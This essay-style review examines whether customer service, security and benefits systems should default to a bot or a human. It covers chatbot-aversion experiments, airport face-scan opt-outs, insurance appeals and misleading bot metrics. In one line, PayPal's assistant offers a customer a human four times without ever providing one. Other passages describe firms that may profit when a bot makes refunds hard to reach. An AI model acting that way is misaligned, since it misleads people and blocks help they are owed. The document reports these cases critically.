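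In a more recent survey, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, asked 3,566 customers about their latest contact with a company's service department. About half (49%) were open to using a chatbot if one had been available, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. Gartner blames this gap on bad experiences, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. However, the wording of the question suggests that many of these customers had no chatbot to use, so the gap does not mean that four in ten turned one down.

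Kagan and colleagues ran three online experiments with more than 1,500 participants to find out what puts people off using bots. Each participant chose repeatedly between a live agent and a bot, knowing the bot's chance of failing. Under the time formula, if every stage takes 20 seconds, the live agent takes 40 seconds in total. A bot averages 30 seconds if it succeeds 75% of the time and 50 seconds if it succeeds 25% of the time.

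Participants made 33 such choices, in sets of 11. The researchers varied the bot's success rate, its speed, and the wait after a failure so that, in each set, each route was faster in five choices and the two tied in one. They picked three of the 33 choices at random and made participants sit through the waits before collecting a fixed fee. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because they would have to wait longer if they had chosen a slow route.

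Someone who cared only about time would have chosen the bot route in about 5.5 choices out of 11. In the first experiment people chose it less often than that in every version. Where the bot was faster on average, the share who took it fell short of the time-saving prediction by between 10 and 70 percentage points. To separate the possible reasons, the researchers compared three versions of the choice:

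| Version | What participants saw | What could put them off the bot route |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, certain | Two unnamed routes; the second always had two service stages of known length | Having to change servers |
| Unlabelled, uncertain | Two unnamed routes; the second had a further stage only if the first failed | Having to change servers, uncertainty |
| Labelled, uncertain | The same routes, named "live agent" and "chatbot" | Having to change servers, uncertainty, the bot itself |

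In the unlabelled version without uncertainty, participants took the two-stage route in 4.47 choices out of 11 when the stages were short and 4.32 when they were long. (The preprint gives these numbers for the other route, apparently by mistake.) Participants had not been told about a bot and knew how long each route would take, so the shortfall reflects a dislike of being passed from one server to another. Kagan and colleagues call this *transfer aversion*. When they made the second stage uncertain, fewer people took the two-stage route, which they attribute to *risk aversion*. Together these make up *gatekeeper aversion*, a reluctance to start with someone or something that may not be able to finish the job.

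The word "chatbot" had a weaker effect. It made no detectable difference when stages averaged 20 seconds, but it put some people off when stages averaged 40 seconds. In two preliminary tests, the researchers gave the human and the bot the same speed and success rate, and participants split almost evenly, with 56 of 113 choosing the human in one test and 49 of 100 in the other. People did not seem to mind the bot itself, but they minded it more when it came with a second queue and a longer wait.

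Participants avoided the bot more when the human service was more realistic. In the third experiment, research assistants played the live agents in an actual chat, and use of the bot route fell by 7 percentage points. In another version, participants had to hold down a button throughout the live service, to make it feel more continuous than the bot's click-through prompts, and use of the bot fell by 10 points. Experiments that only show the word "chatbot" on a screen may therefore understate how much customers would avoid one.

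The main implication for the choice of default is that much of the resistance to a bot comes from what happens after it fails. A company can improve that without building a better bot, for example by passing the customer's details along so that the human agent does not start from scratch. Dada and colleagues report survey evidence that customers prefer transfers in which the first agent explains the problem to the second before leaving the call.

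The laboratory bot also handled failure unusually well. In most versions, it told people when it could not help and transferred them to an agent who was certain to solve the problem. Participants also knew the odds beforehand. PayPal's assistant, which offered Pollick a human four times without providing one, did none of this. Real customers may therefore have better reasons to avoid a bot than the participants did. But the participants had only a minute or two at stake and no problem of their own, so the experiments provide little evidence of how persistent people are when a company owes them money.

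### Making the bot route more attractive

Kagan and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. One was to show participants the average total time for each route. This had no significant effect when the stages were short, but when they were long it increased use of the bot by up to 20 percentage points in some choices. Participants could have worked out the averages from what they already knew, so the display probably helped by sparing them the arithmetic.

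The other remedy was a bot that admitted when it had no solution. Some participants faced this honest bot, and others faced one that always suggested a solution, right or wrong. With short stages, more people used the honest bot, by about 5 to 10 percentage points in the choices where the bot saved time, but with long stages the difference disappeared. The abstract of the journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports the aversions but leaves out both remedies, so the remedies are probably the more tentative part of the work.

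The researchers then used a queueing model to estimate how much such changes would save a company in staffing. Moving customers up the line after the bot had failed them saved the most of any single change, cutting staffing costs by an estimated 11.5% to 14.7% at best, depending on how capable the bot was. Adding the time display and the honest bot raised the saving to as much as 19.7%. The savings arise because more people try the bot first when they lose less if it fails.

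In these experiments, the wait for a human after the bot failed was one of the things that kept people from trying it. This weakens the common objection that everybody would take a quick exit and leave the bot unused. A company that wants people to use its bot for routine questions therefore has a commercial reason to make a human easy to reach. That reason is weaker for refunds and claims, where the company may save more when people give up than when they use the bot.

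### Telling people that they are talking to a bot

Kagan's participants knew which route led to a bot, but customers often don't, and finding out can change what they do. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

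More recent results with disclosed bots show smaller effects. Jabarian and Henkel's interviewer introduced itself as an AI at the start of every call. The applicants it interviewed were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend as those who had spoken to a recruiter (8.97 against 8.84 on a ten-point scale). They accepted 92% of job offers, compared with 94% after a human interview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, these applicants wanted a job and could not get one by hanging up, whereas someone who receives a loan offer may be happy to go without the loan.

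Tannenbaum also ran an experiment between May and September 2026 on 20 websites with staffed live chat. The sites randomly assigned visitors to their usual employees or to a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with an employee. These results call for caution because Tannenbaum's company makes the AI agent and because the comparison covers only visitors who started a chat. The AI greeted visitors on product pages after 25 seconds, while the human chat kept each site's usual format, so the two may have attracted different kinds of people.

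Neither of these experiments hid the AI's identity from a comparison group, so they cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, isolates that effect in a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would match people with employers than when they said a human would do it. It was lower by about the same amount compared with not saying who or what would do the matching. Mentioning the human therefore raised participation little compared with saying nothing, perhaps because people assume a human will do the matching unless they are told otherwise.

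Disclosure helps with the first step of the recourse chain, since people who don't know a machine is involved have less reason to ask for a human. But the jobseekers who stayed away did not get a human by doing so. If people with claims and complaints reacted the same way, a notice saying only "this is an AI" could conceivably leave them worse off than no notice. A notice that also tells them how to reach a human seems safer, though none of these experiments tested one.

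Human review seems to make people feel better about being refused by a machine. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. The applicants were reacting to the procedure, so an organisation might get much of the same goodwill from a review that never changed a decision.

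### The missing trial of the default itself

The most useful trial for this question would take people with the same kind of problem, start half with a bot and half with a human, let everyone switch, and count how many problems got solved. No such trial seems to have been published.

Tannenbaum's experiment partly resembles a test of defaults, because visitors who started with the AI could ask it to hand them over to a human. But visitors who started with an employee could not choose the AI instead, and all the visitors were shopping, not disputing anything. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the applicants assigned to one kind of interviewer were not offered the other. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues compared workers who supervised an AI with workers who handled every chat themselves, but customers could not choose which they got. A simpler chatbot had already screened the customers in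 both groups, so even the comparison group had not started with a human.

The pension and laboratory results make it likely that a human default would lead more people to speak to a human than a machine default would, and that poorer people would be slower to leave either one. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension has little reason to obstruct those who want to leave, whereas a company that owes refunds may gain from making it slow and confusing to get past the bot. That would make a machine default harder to leave than a pension default. People could leave a human default more readily than a pension default, because it may come with a queue, and some who would have preferred a human may take the bot after ten minutes on hold.

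Besides measuring who ends up with a bot and who with a person, an experiment needs to measure what happens to them afterward. Jabarian and Henkel could track whether applicants got a job offer and were still employed a month later, which is far better than asking how they liked the interview. A customer service experiment could have independent reviewers check a random sample of refusals in each group, including those of people who gave up, and count how many of the mistaken refusals the company had corrected.

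Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose 12% of wrongly refused people get a correction under a machine default, as in the hypothetical example in the first section, and 18% get one under a human default. Detecting that difference at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 550 wrongly refused people in each group. If 2% of contacts ended in a wrongful refusal, each group would need roughly 28,000 contacts, a small fraction of what Alibaba logged in one month. It would be harder to persuade a company to find out how many people it had wrongly refused. Until one does, the closest substitute is the record of what people do under the defaults that organisations already use, such as those at airport face scans, although nobody has assigned people to these defaults at random.

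## Field records of who asks for a human

American airports hold one of the largest records of how people respond to a machine default. A traveller hands over an ID and looks into a camera, and software checks whether the face matches the ID. Travellers who would prefer an officer to check have to ask.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the face scans at security checkpoints. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) explains that the software compares a new photo with the one on the traveller's ID. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, noted in a May 2025 staff report that travellers opt in to some TSA programmes and must opt out of others. Members of PreCheck, a scheme for pre-screened travellers, can sign up for a lane that recognises them by face alone. At an ordinary checkpoint, the officer takes the photo unless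 the traveller objects.

A second agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), scans the faces of travellers who enter or leave the United States. At airports, its software compares each face with photos the government already holds of the people due on the flight. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule that governs these scans, lets American citizens decline but allows the agency to require a photo from everyone else.

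If the software finds no match, an officer or airline employee is supposed to check the passport by hand. This combines automatic escalation with something close to an asymmetric default.

### How many travellers decline

CBP has counted how many American citizens refuse its scans:

| Where | How CBP counted | Share who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving by air, one airport | Two-day sample of 13,000 travellers, 2019 | 0.18% |
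| Leaving by air | Time and motion study, August 2021 | 0.28% |
| Arriving by air | Internal records | 0.13% |
| Arriving on foot | Internal records | 0.21% |

The 2019 figure is based on about 23 people, so chance alone could have put it anywhere from roughly 0.11% to 0.27%. Members of the public objected that it was too low, and the 2021 study produced a higher one. CBP describes the 0.28% as a share of outbound travellers. If the count included foreigners, who cannot decline, the rate among citizens would be higher, perhaps double if half the passengers were American, but still well under 1%.

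Perhaps most travellers don't mind the scan, but they may also not know they can refuse it, or not want to hold up a queue. U.S. Customs and Border Protection concedes that some locations have lacked adequate signs and that the manual check may be slower. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit* cites a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that privacy notices varied between airports and that airline contractors were often unsure what to do when someone declined.

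Many more people may prefer a human than object to the machine, as in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, but CBP's counts cannot show such a gap.

These records also provide little evidence about people with a grievance. A traveller who accepts the scan nearly always gets through, so privacy is usually the only benefit of asking for a human. More people would presumably ask if the machine had just stopped them from boarding.

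### What travellers reported

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants TSA to halt its face scans, asked travellers to fill in a "scorecard" about their trip. Buolamwini and colleagues analysed 420 scorecards from 91 airports, covering flights between March 2024 and June 2025. Four travellers, about 1%, said an officer had asked aloud for their consent, and 55.5% had seen no sign about the right to decline.

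The scorecards make it possible to follow the recourse chain with real numbers. Of the 411 travellers who said whether they had asked to opt out, 83 had not known that they could. Another 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance to object, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. Just 8 gave no such reason for staying silent. The remaining 237 asked, and 195 of them got out of the scan. If everyone except the first 83 knew about the right, the chain works out as:

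0.80 (knew) × 0.72 (asked) × 0.82 (succeeded) = 0.47

So fewer than half avoided the scan, in a group with far more objectors than an ordinary queue.

The League recruited people through its website, social media and newsletters, in a campaign that also told them they could decline. The airport in Boston, the League's home city, accounted for 49 of the 420 scorecards, more than any other airport. The opt-out requests are the best evidence that these travellers were unusual: 58% of them asked to opt out, compared with at most 0.28% in CBP's counts. The two agencies' scans differ, but hardly enough to explain a more than 200-fold gap.

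This self-selection biases different figures in different directions. People who follow the League probably know more about their rights than most, so ignorance of the right to decline may well be more common among ordinary travellers. Reports of bad treatment are probably overrepresented, because a traveller insulted by an officer has more reason to fill in a form than one who had no trouble. The finding about spoken notice seems the most reliable, because officers would have to mention the option before they usually know who will object, and TSA relies on signs to inform people anyway.

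The League found that 67% of travellers reported negative treatment, but that percentage covers only the 192 who described how officers had treated them. The 130 people who reported negative treatment represent 31% of all the scorecards. Some said officers had told them that the scan was mandatory, that declining would put them on a list, or that it was "too late" to opt out.

Two accounts from the Las Vegas airport in March 2025 suggest that the ease of declining the scan depends heavily on the officer. One traveller said the scan was optional and got a manual check straight away. The other waited five minutes while an officer took the documents to another lane, then five more while she examined them. The officer advised the traveller to "consider just allowing the photo next time". TSA's stated policy is that declining takes no longer and that travellers who decline keep their place in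 line.

A person who speaks little English would find it harder to argue with either officer. One traveller at LaGuardia pointed out that the signs also didn't help passengers who could not read English or Spanish.

TSA's complaint system had no category for face scans, and its records alone would suggest much less concern about them. The oversight board found only 97 complaints that mentioned the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, at an agency that receives about 2,000 reports a day. The League, which asked about the scans specifically, collected 864 responses between 2023 and June 2025.

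### The case for the scan

Software is probably better than officers at deciding whether a face matches a photo. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photos on ID cards and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up* cites government tests in which TSA's systems made the same kind of error less than 0.001% of the time. The two sets of tests used different photos and conditions, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very wide.

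The software makes more errors for some groups than for others. According to the oversight board's figures, quoted by Buolamwini and colleagues, it produced 5.36 times as many false matches for West African women aged 65 and over as for Central American males aged 12 to 20. At a checkpoint, a false match lets an impostor through. False rejections, which delay genuine travellers, were most frequent among West Africans, at 0.21%, or 9% above the average.

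The software's average false rejection rate, about 0.2%, is close to the share of citizens who decline CBP's scans. Its failures may therefore send about as many people to a human as the right to ask for one does. The comparison is rough because it uses test results for one agency's software and another agency's travellers, but it shows that when few people ask for a human, automatic escalation can account for many of those who reach one.

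CBP puts the annual cost of its scanning programme at $122 million and the savings at $54 million, using a 3% discount rate. It justifies the difference with security benefits it could not quantify, such as catching people who use someone else's passport. It also argues that officers who spend less time comparing photos can spend more time looking for suspicious behaviour.

### A bill to reverse the default

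In May 2025 six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, which would limit TSA's use of the scans. Biometric Update reported that the bill would make an officer's ID check the default and reserve the scan for travellers who opted in. But EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the bill, said it would write the ability to opt out into law. If travellers only had a right to opt out, the scan would remain the default for anyone who said nothing, and the main change would be that TSA could no longer make it mandatory.

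Airlines, airports and makers of biometric systems opposed the bill. They argued that returning to manual checks would lengthen queues, and estimated that TSA would have to shift nearly 75% of its budget to its workforce. AAAE's *Facial Recognition Bill Pulled from Senate Commerce Business Meeting* (2025), a notice from the airport executives' association, objected to both the bill and a proposed substitute.

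The Senate Commerce Committee dropped the bill from its agenda on 30 July 2025. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said some members had questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). Other Republicans accused TSA of lobbying against the bill. When asked about this, John Kennedy, one of the sponsors, said "hell yes". LegiScan's *US SB1691* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the committee in May.

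The argument about queues depends on how many people would choose the scan if they had to opt in. Frequent flyers have a good reason to sign up if it saves them time, as some PreCheck members already do. But the pension studies suggest that many people who don't object to the scan would never get round to signing up.

Active choice would avoid that problem. If TSA asked each of the roughly 2.5 million people it screens each day which check they wanted, and asking took three seconds, officers would spend about 2,000 hours a day on it. That is a significant amount of time, but much less than going back to manual checks for everybody would take.

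### Who appeals when an insurer refuses

Travellers who never ask for a human seldom lose much. Most patients whose health insurer refuses to pay do not appeal either, though they can lose a great deal. Whether an employee or software made the refusal, the patient or their doctor usually has to act to get it reviewed.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiled insurers' figures in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025). Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, refused 19% of claims for care within their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals, and 44% of the appeals succeeded. Some refusals don't need an appeal, since a clinic may correct a billing error and send the claim again.

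Refusals of prior authorisation are more serious because they come before the treatment and can prevent it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older and disabled Americans. In 2023, the insurers refused 3.2 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

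It is tempting to conclude that four refusals in five were wrong. But the share of all refusals that insurers reversed on appeal was much smaller:

0.117 × 0.817 = 0.096

Of every 100 refusals, about 10 were overturned on appeal, 2 were upheld, and people never appealed the other 88. The 82% success rate covers only the refusals that people appealed. The share of all refusals that could have been reversed on appeal is therefore anywhere from about 10%, if appeals in all 88 cases would have failed, to about 98%, if they would all have succeeded.

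The 88 are probably weaker on average, because doctors file many of the appeals and a busy practice will put its effort into cases it expects to win. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to pursue them or have a doctor who won't do the paperwork.

A random sample of refusals avoids the problem because it does not depend on who appeals. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general, used a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

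Suppose the same 13% of refusals were wrongful in 2023. If every successful appeal corrected one of them, appeals would have corrected nearly 10 of the 13 in each 100 refusals and left more than 3 among the 88 that nobody appealed, so about 4% of unappealed refusals would be wrong. If successful appeals corrected none of the 13, because they all succeeded for other reasons, about 15% of unappealed refusals would be wrong.

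Both numbers are far below 82%. Even at those rates, insurers would have wrongly refused between 110,000 and 416,000 requests that nobody appealed. This is only a rough estimate, because it uses an error rate from one week four years earlier. It may also understate how many people would have won on appeal, since an appeal can succeed because the doctor sends in a record that was missing the first time.

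Medicare Advantage escalates some cases automatically. An insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal must forward the case to an independent reviewer, but this helps only people who appealed. Some states instead require a clinician to make the refusal, so patients don't have to ask for a human, but this doesn't ensure that the clinician reads the file closely.

### Does hassle screen out weak cases?

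The screening argument for a machine default assumes that hassle deters weak cases more than strong ones. Whether it does depends on what people know about their own case. Someone deciding whether to appeal will do it if:

(chance of winning, as they see it) × (amount at stake) > hassle

Suppose two people each dispute $500, and the hassle of appealing is equivalent to losing $200. One has a valid claim but thinks the chance of winning is only 30%, so an appeal looks worth $150 and they give up. The other has an invalid claim but puts the chance at 60%, so they go ahead for an expected $300. In this example, the hassle selects for people who are confident of winning. It can also be a greater burden for people who are ill, work irregular shifts or struggle with the language of the form.

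In Indonesia, the hassle of applying did help direct aid to the poor, roughly as its defenders hope. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a cash programme for the poor in 400 villages. Households in some villages had to apply, while the government automatically assessed households in the others using the same asset test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where households had to apply. Better-off households there mostly expected to fail the test and did not apply. But when the researchers made applying more burdensome, targeting did not improve further.

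The Indonesian households could guess how the test would turn out, but a patient who gets a refusal with a billing code on it often can't predict the outcome.

Closing Social Security offices in the United States, which help people apply for disability benefits, had the opposite result. Deshpande and Li (2019) found in *Who Is Screened Out?* that after an office closed, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The larger drop in recipients indicates that the added hassle did not mainly deter people with weak cases.

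Suppose that 1,000 people used to apply and 500 qualified, and that after the closure 900 apply and 420 qualify. The number of successful applicants has fallen by 80, but the number of unsuccessful ones has fallen by only 20, from 500 to 480. Some of those 80 may have applied anyway and failed because nobody helped them with the form. The study also suggests that disadvantaged people were affected most, as the falls were largest among people with little education, low previous earnings and moderately severe conditions.

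Deshpande and Li also found that crowding at the neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey or the loss of information. So an understaffed office can screen out the same people as a bad phone menu, even if it is open to everyone.

Evidence from food assistance supports the screening argument more. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for help but had not enrolled. Within nine months, 6% of those who received no outreach had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The additional enrollees were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than people who enrolled without prompting. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language,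 so an offer of help does not necessarily reach the people who face the highest barriers.

A welfare agency with a limited budget might reasonably care that hassle keeps out the less needy. But a well-off customer is owed a $60 refund just as much as a poor one, so for refunds and insurance claims, hassle is useful only if it separates valid claims from invalid ones.

Indiana did something close to replacing a human default with a machine default. Starting in 2007, it moved welfare cases in about two-thirds of its counties from local caseworkers to a remote system run by IBM, with call centres and online forms. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) found that a year later enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties.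 The new system also made mistakes, so the hassle of using it was not the only cause.

Wu and Meyer then separated first-time applicants from existing recipients who had to prove again that they qualified. The system mostly screened out the less needy among new applicants, but the more needy among existing recipients. This may explain part of the disagreement between the other studies, since the Indonesian and Pennsylvanian experiments dealt with new applicants, though the Social Security closures did too. Someone contesting a refused treatment, or trying to recover money from a hacked account as Amy Pollick did, seems more like Indiana's existing recipients, who stood to lose something they already depended on.

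## Company data and customer surveys on automated service

Phone and chat systems log every transfer, so a company can easily count how many people reach a human. Finding out whether people's problems were solved takes more work, because someone has to ask them or check their cases afterwards. Most figures that companies publish about their bots therefore describe whether contacts ended with the bot or with a human.

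### What companies count

Suppose 1,000 people start a chat with a company's bot. The bot solves the problem for 400 of them, 300 reach a human, and the other 300 give up. The company can truthfully report a deflection rate of 70%, although its bot solved only 40% of the problems.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | Contacts that ended without reaching a human | 70% |
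| Containment rate | Contacts that started with the bot and ended there | 70% |
| Abandonment rate | Contacts that the customer gave up on | 30% |
| Bot resolution rate | Contacts in which the bot solved the problem | 40% |
| Overall resolution rate | Contacts in which the bot or a human solved the problem | 64%, if humans solve 80% of theirs |
| Repeat contact rate | Contacts that the customer followed with another about the same problem | 15%, if only half of those who gave up try again |

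The deflection rate can go up because the bot is failing. If those 150 people try again the next day and the bot fails them a second time, the company has had 1,150 chats, of which 850 ended without a human. Its deflection rate has risen from 70% to 74%.

A resolution rate is more informative, but it depends on how the company decides a problem is solved. The easiest method is to count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't come back, but many of those customers gave up. In the example, 150 people gave up for good, and counting their problems as solved would raise the bot's resolution rate from 40% to 55%. A survey at the end of the chat avoids that assumption, but people who have left in frustration won't answer it.

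### What auditors found at two public agencies

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, gets results close to those in the example on its national phone line. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA OIG, 2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that the line served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. Employees spoke to about 33 million of them, and automation handled almost 35 million. Another 25 million calls ended without service. Some of these callers hung up, missed a callback or heard a message telling them to ring later. Others were waiting for a callback that the agency cancelled at the end of the day.

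Of roughly 93 million calls, 36% reached an employee, 37% ended with automation and 27% did neither. The share of *people* who got neither is probably lower, since someone who hung up and tried again counts more than once. A call handled by automation also didn't necessarily solve the caller's problem. Automation went from handling about 300,000 calls a month in the previous year to almost 2.9 million a month in this one, though the later number may be somewhat inflated because the agency counted automated responses instead of calls until April. Much of the growth came from a new system that includes a chatbot with answers to 74 common questions.

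The agency offers its survey only to callers who have spoken to an employee. On average, 87% of those who answered said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact, but this figure leaves out everyone who dealt only with automation.

The official waiting time has a similar gap. In September 2025 it averaged 7 minutes, but the agency counts people who accept its first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Those who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took 62 minutes. An average of 7 minutes implies that about 37% of callers stayed on the line, so the average time to reach an employee was roughly:

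0.37 × 19 + 0.63 × 62 ≈ 46 minutes

Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than holding because people can do something else in the meantime. The 46-minute figure therefore overstates the burden, but it is a better guide than the 7-minute figure to when a caller will get help. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) quotes a critic who said that true waits were more than three times what the agency's commissioner had claimed. The agency replied that the auditors had found its figures accurate, but the auditors had confirmed only that it calculated the average correctly by its own definition.

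Staffing changed that year along with automation. The number of employees available to answer the line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day onto the phones, and the official wait dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Those employees do not do their usual work on the days they answer calls. Management told the auditors it had seen no major problems at the field offices, but the auditors did not check this. Any crowding there would matter, since Deshpande and Li found that crowding at field offices kept people from getting disability benefits.

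The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, kept records too poor to support even this kind of calculation. It introduced live chat with employees in 2017 and added chatbots in 2021, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the auditors found records of one employee handling 603 chats at once in a system that allows three. FedScoop adds that the agency's reports for 2023 and 2024 listed 613,056 live chats but 635,684 codes for how they had ended.

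MeriTalk reports that only 290,181 of those codes marked a chat as resolved. That would be about 46%, although the auditors warned that the data did not allow a precise rate. These were chats with human employees. Many taxpayers had got past the bot and reached a person, but then the chat dropped or the employee sent them back to the phone lines. In September 2022, the IRS also stopped surveying people after live chats, so it could not ask them what had gone wrong.

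The IRS's main phone statistic also gives a favorable picture of its service. The agency reported an 87% "level of service" for the 2025 filing season, but employees answered only 32% of all calls, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. The 87% figure leaves out calls to compliance departments and calls that end with automation. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads a watchdog office inside the IRS, wants the agency to stop using the measure as a benchmark.

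The IRS planned to introduce a measure of the overall percentage of inquiries "resolved" by October 2026. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency would add the calls and live chats it answered to the paper cases it closed, and compare the total with everything it received. An answered call would therefore count as resolved whatever the employee said. The Advocate's office replied that the measure must also capture whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

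### What companies report about their own bots

Most of what the public knows about commercial bots comes from the companies that run or sell them, because no inspector general audits a private company's chat logs. Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay later, has released more data than most. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month* reprints Klarna's announcement from early 2024. In its first month, the bot held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

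The 2-minute figure probably covers only the chats that the bot handled. Humans still took a third of the chats, and if those lasted 11 minutes each, the average for all chats would be at least 3.7 minutes.

Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the closest thing to evidence that the bot solved problems. But Klarna did not give the starting rate, so the drop could have been from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%. The difference matters because repeat contact can be common. In Alibaba's experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact within a week. Some of Klarna's drop could also have come from customers giving up.

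Klarna's costs did not fall faster after the bot launched in February 2024, although one might expect them to if it took over that much work. The newsletter Fintech Takes looked at the company's stock market filing, which lists customer service and operations costs of $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs therefore fell by $47 million (about 16%) in the year before the launch and by $37 million (about 15%) in the year of the launch. The bot may have kept costs falling while the business grew, but there is no sudden drop that would show its effect.

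In 2025 Klarna appeared to change its approach to automated customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). That September he told Reuters that the company had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

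The change was modest. The new recruitment scheme had two agents when Siemiatkowski announced it, and he hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand human agents that Klarna used through contractors. So the company had kept a large human workforce even when it was most enthusiastic about AI. Its own staff had shrunk from 5,000 to about 3,000, but those figures cover every department and exclude the contractors. The bot's workload kept growing, and in November 2025 Klarna put it at the equivalent of 853 full-time agents and the savings at about $60 million, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025).

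Klarna therefore still has a machine default, but it now promises access to a human more explicitly. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the company says customers can ask for a human or a callback if the assistant cannot resolve an issue. Reaching a human can matter because agents may write off a debt when a customer is vulnerable enough to warrant it. Klarna also surveys people after they contact first-line support and tracks whether it resolved their issue. The company does not give the survey results, and it has set no time-bound targets for its effects on consumers.

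Salesforce, an American software company, sells a system of AI agents called Agentforce and uses it to answer questions on its own help site. Salesforce reported that after a year Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of customers' questions, with about the same customer satisfaction as human agents. If that rate held throughout, Agentforce failed to resolve nearly a million conversations. In its account of how it reorganised its support staff, Salesforce does not explain what counts as resolved or how many of those customers went on to reach a human.

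A company that sells the product has an interest in reporting a high number, but 63% is believable for software support. People visit a software help site mostly to find out how to do something, and the answer is often in the documentation. A customer who disputes a charge needs someone to make a decision, so a bot with the same abilities would probably resolve fewer of those cases unless the company let it pay refunds.

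### What customers say they want

In surveys, large majorities say they prefer humans. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1609, cites two such surveys. In the first, by the polling group Data for Progress, 70% of Americans called it "frustrating" to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. That wording covers decades-old phone menus as well as AI agents. People who find a system frustrating can also still prefer it to a long wait on hold.

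The second survey asked about waiting, which makes it more useful. Ori Faran, who wrote about it for *Forbes* in 2024, had his own company question 594 consumers, and 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. But only 12% of that group would wait more than five minutes, and another 16% would wait eleven minutes or longer. As a share of everyone in the survey:

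0.81 × (0.12 + 0.16) ≈ 0.23

Fewer than a quarter would wait more than five minutes for a human, and only 13% would wait eleven minutes or more. AB 1609 gives companies longer than that, 15 minutes, to connect a customer. A company could cite the survey as evidence that most people will settle for a bot once there is a queue. As quoted, the question did not say whether the assistant could solve the problem, so people had to guess, probably from their experience with earlier bots.

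When a machine is fast and works, many people use it, as they did in the experiments by Jabarian and Henkel and by Kagan and colleagues. This behaviour is compatible with the survey answers if people say "a human" to mean someone who can fix the problem. The experiments are less informative about disputes, because neither involved people whom a machine had just refused.

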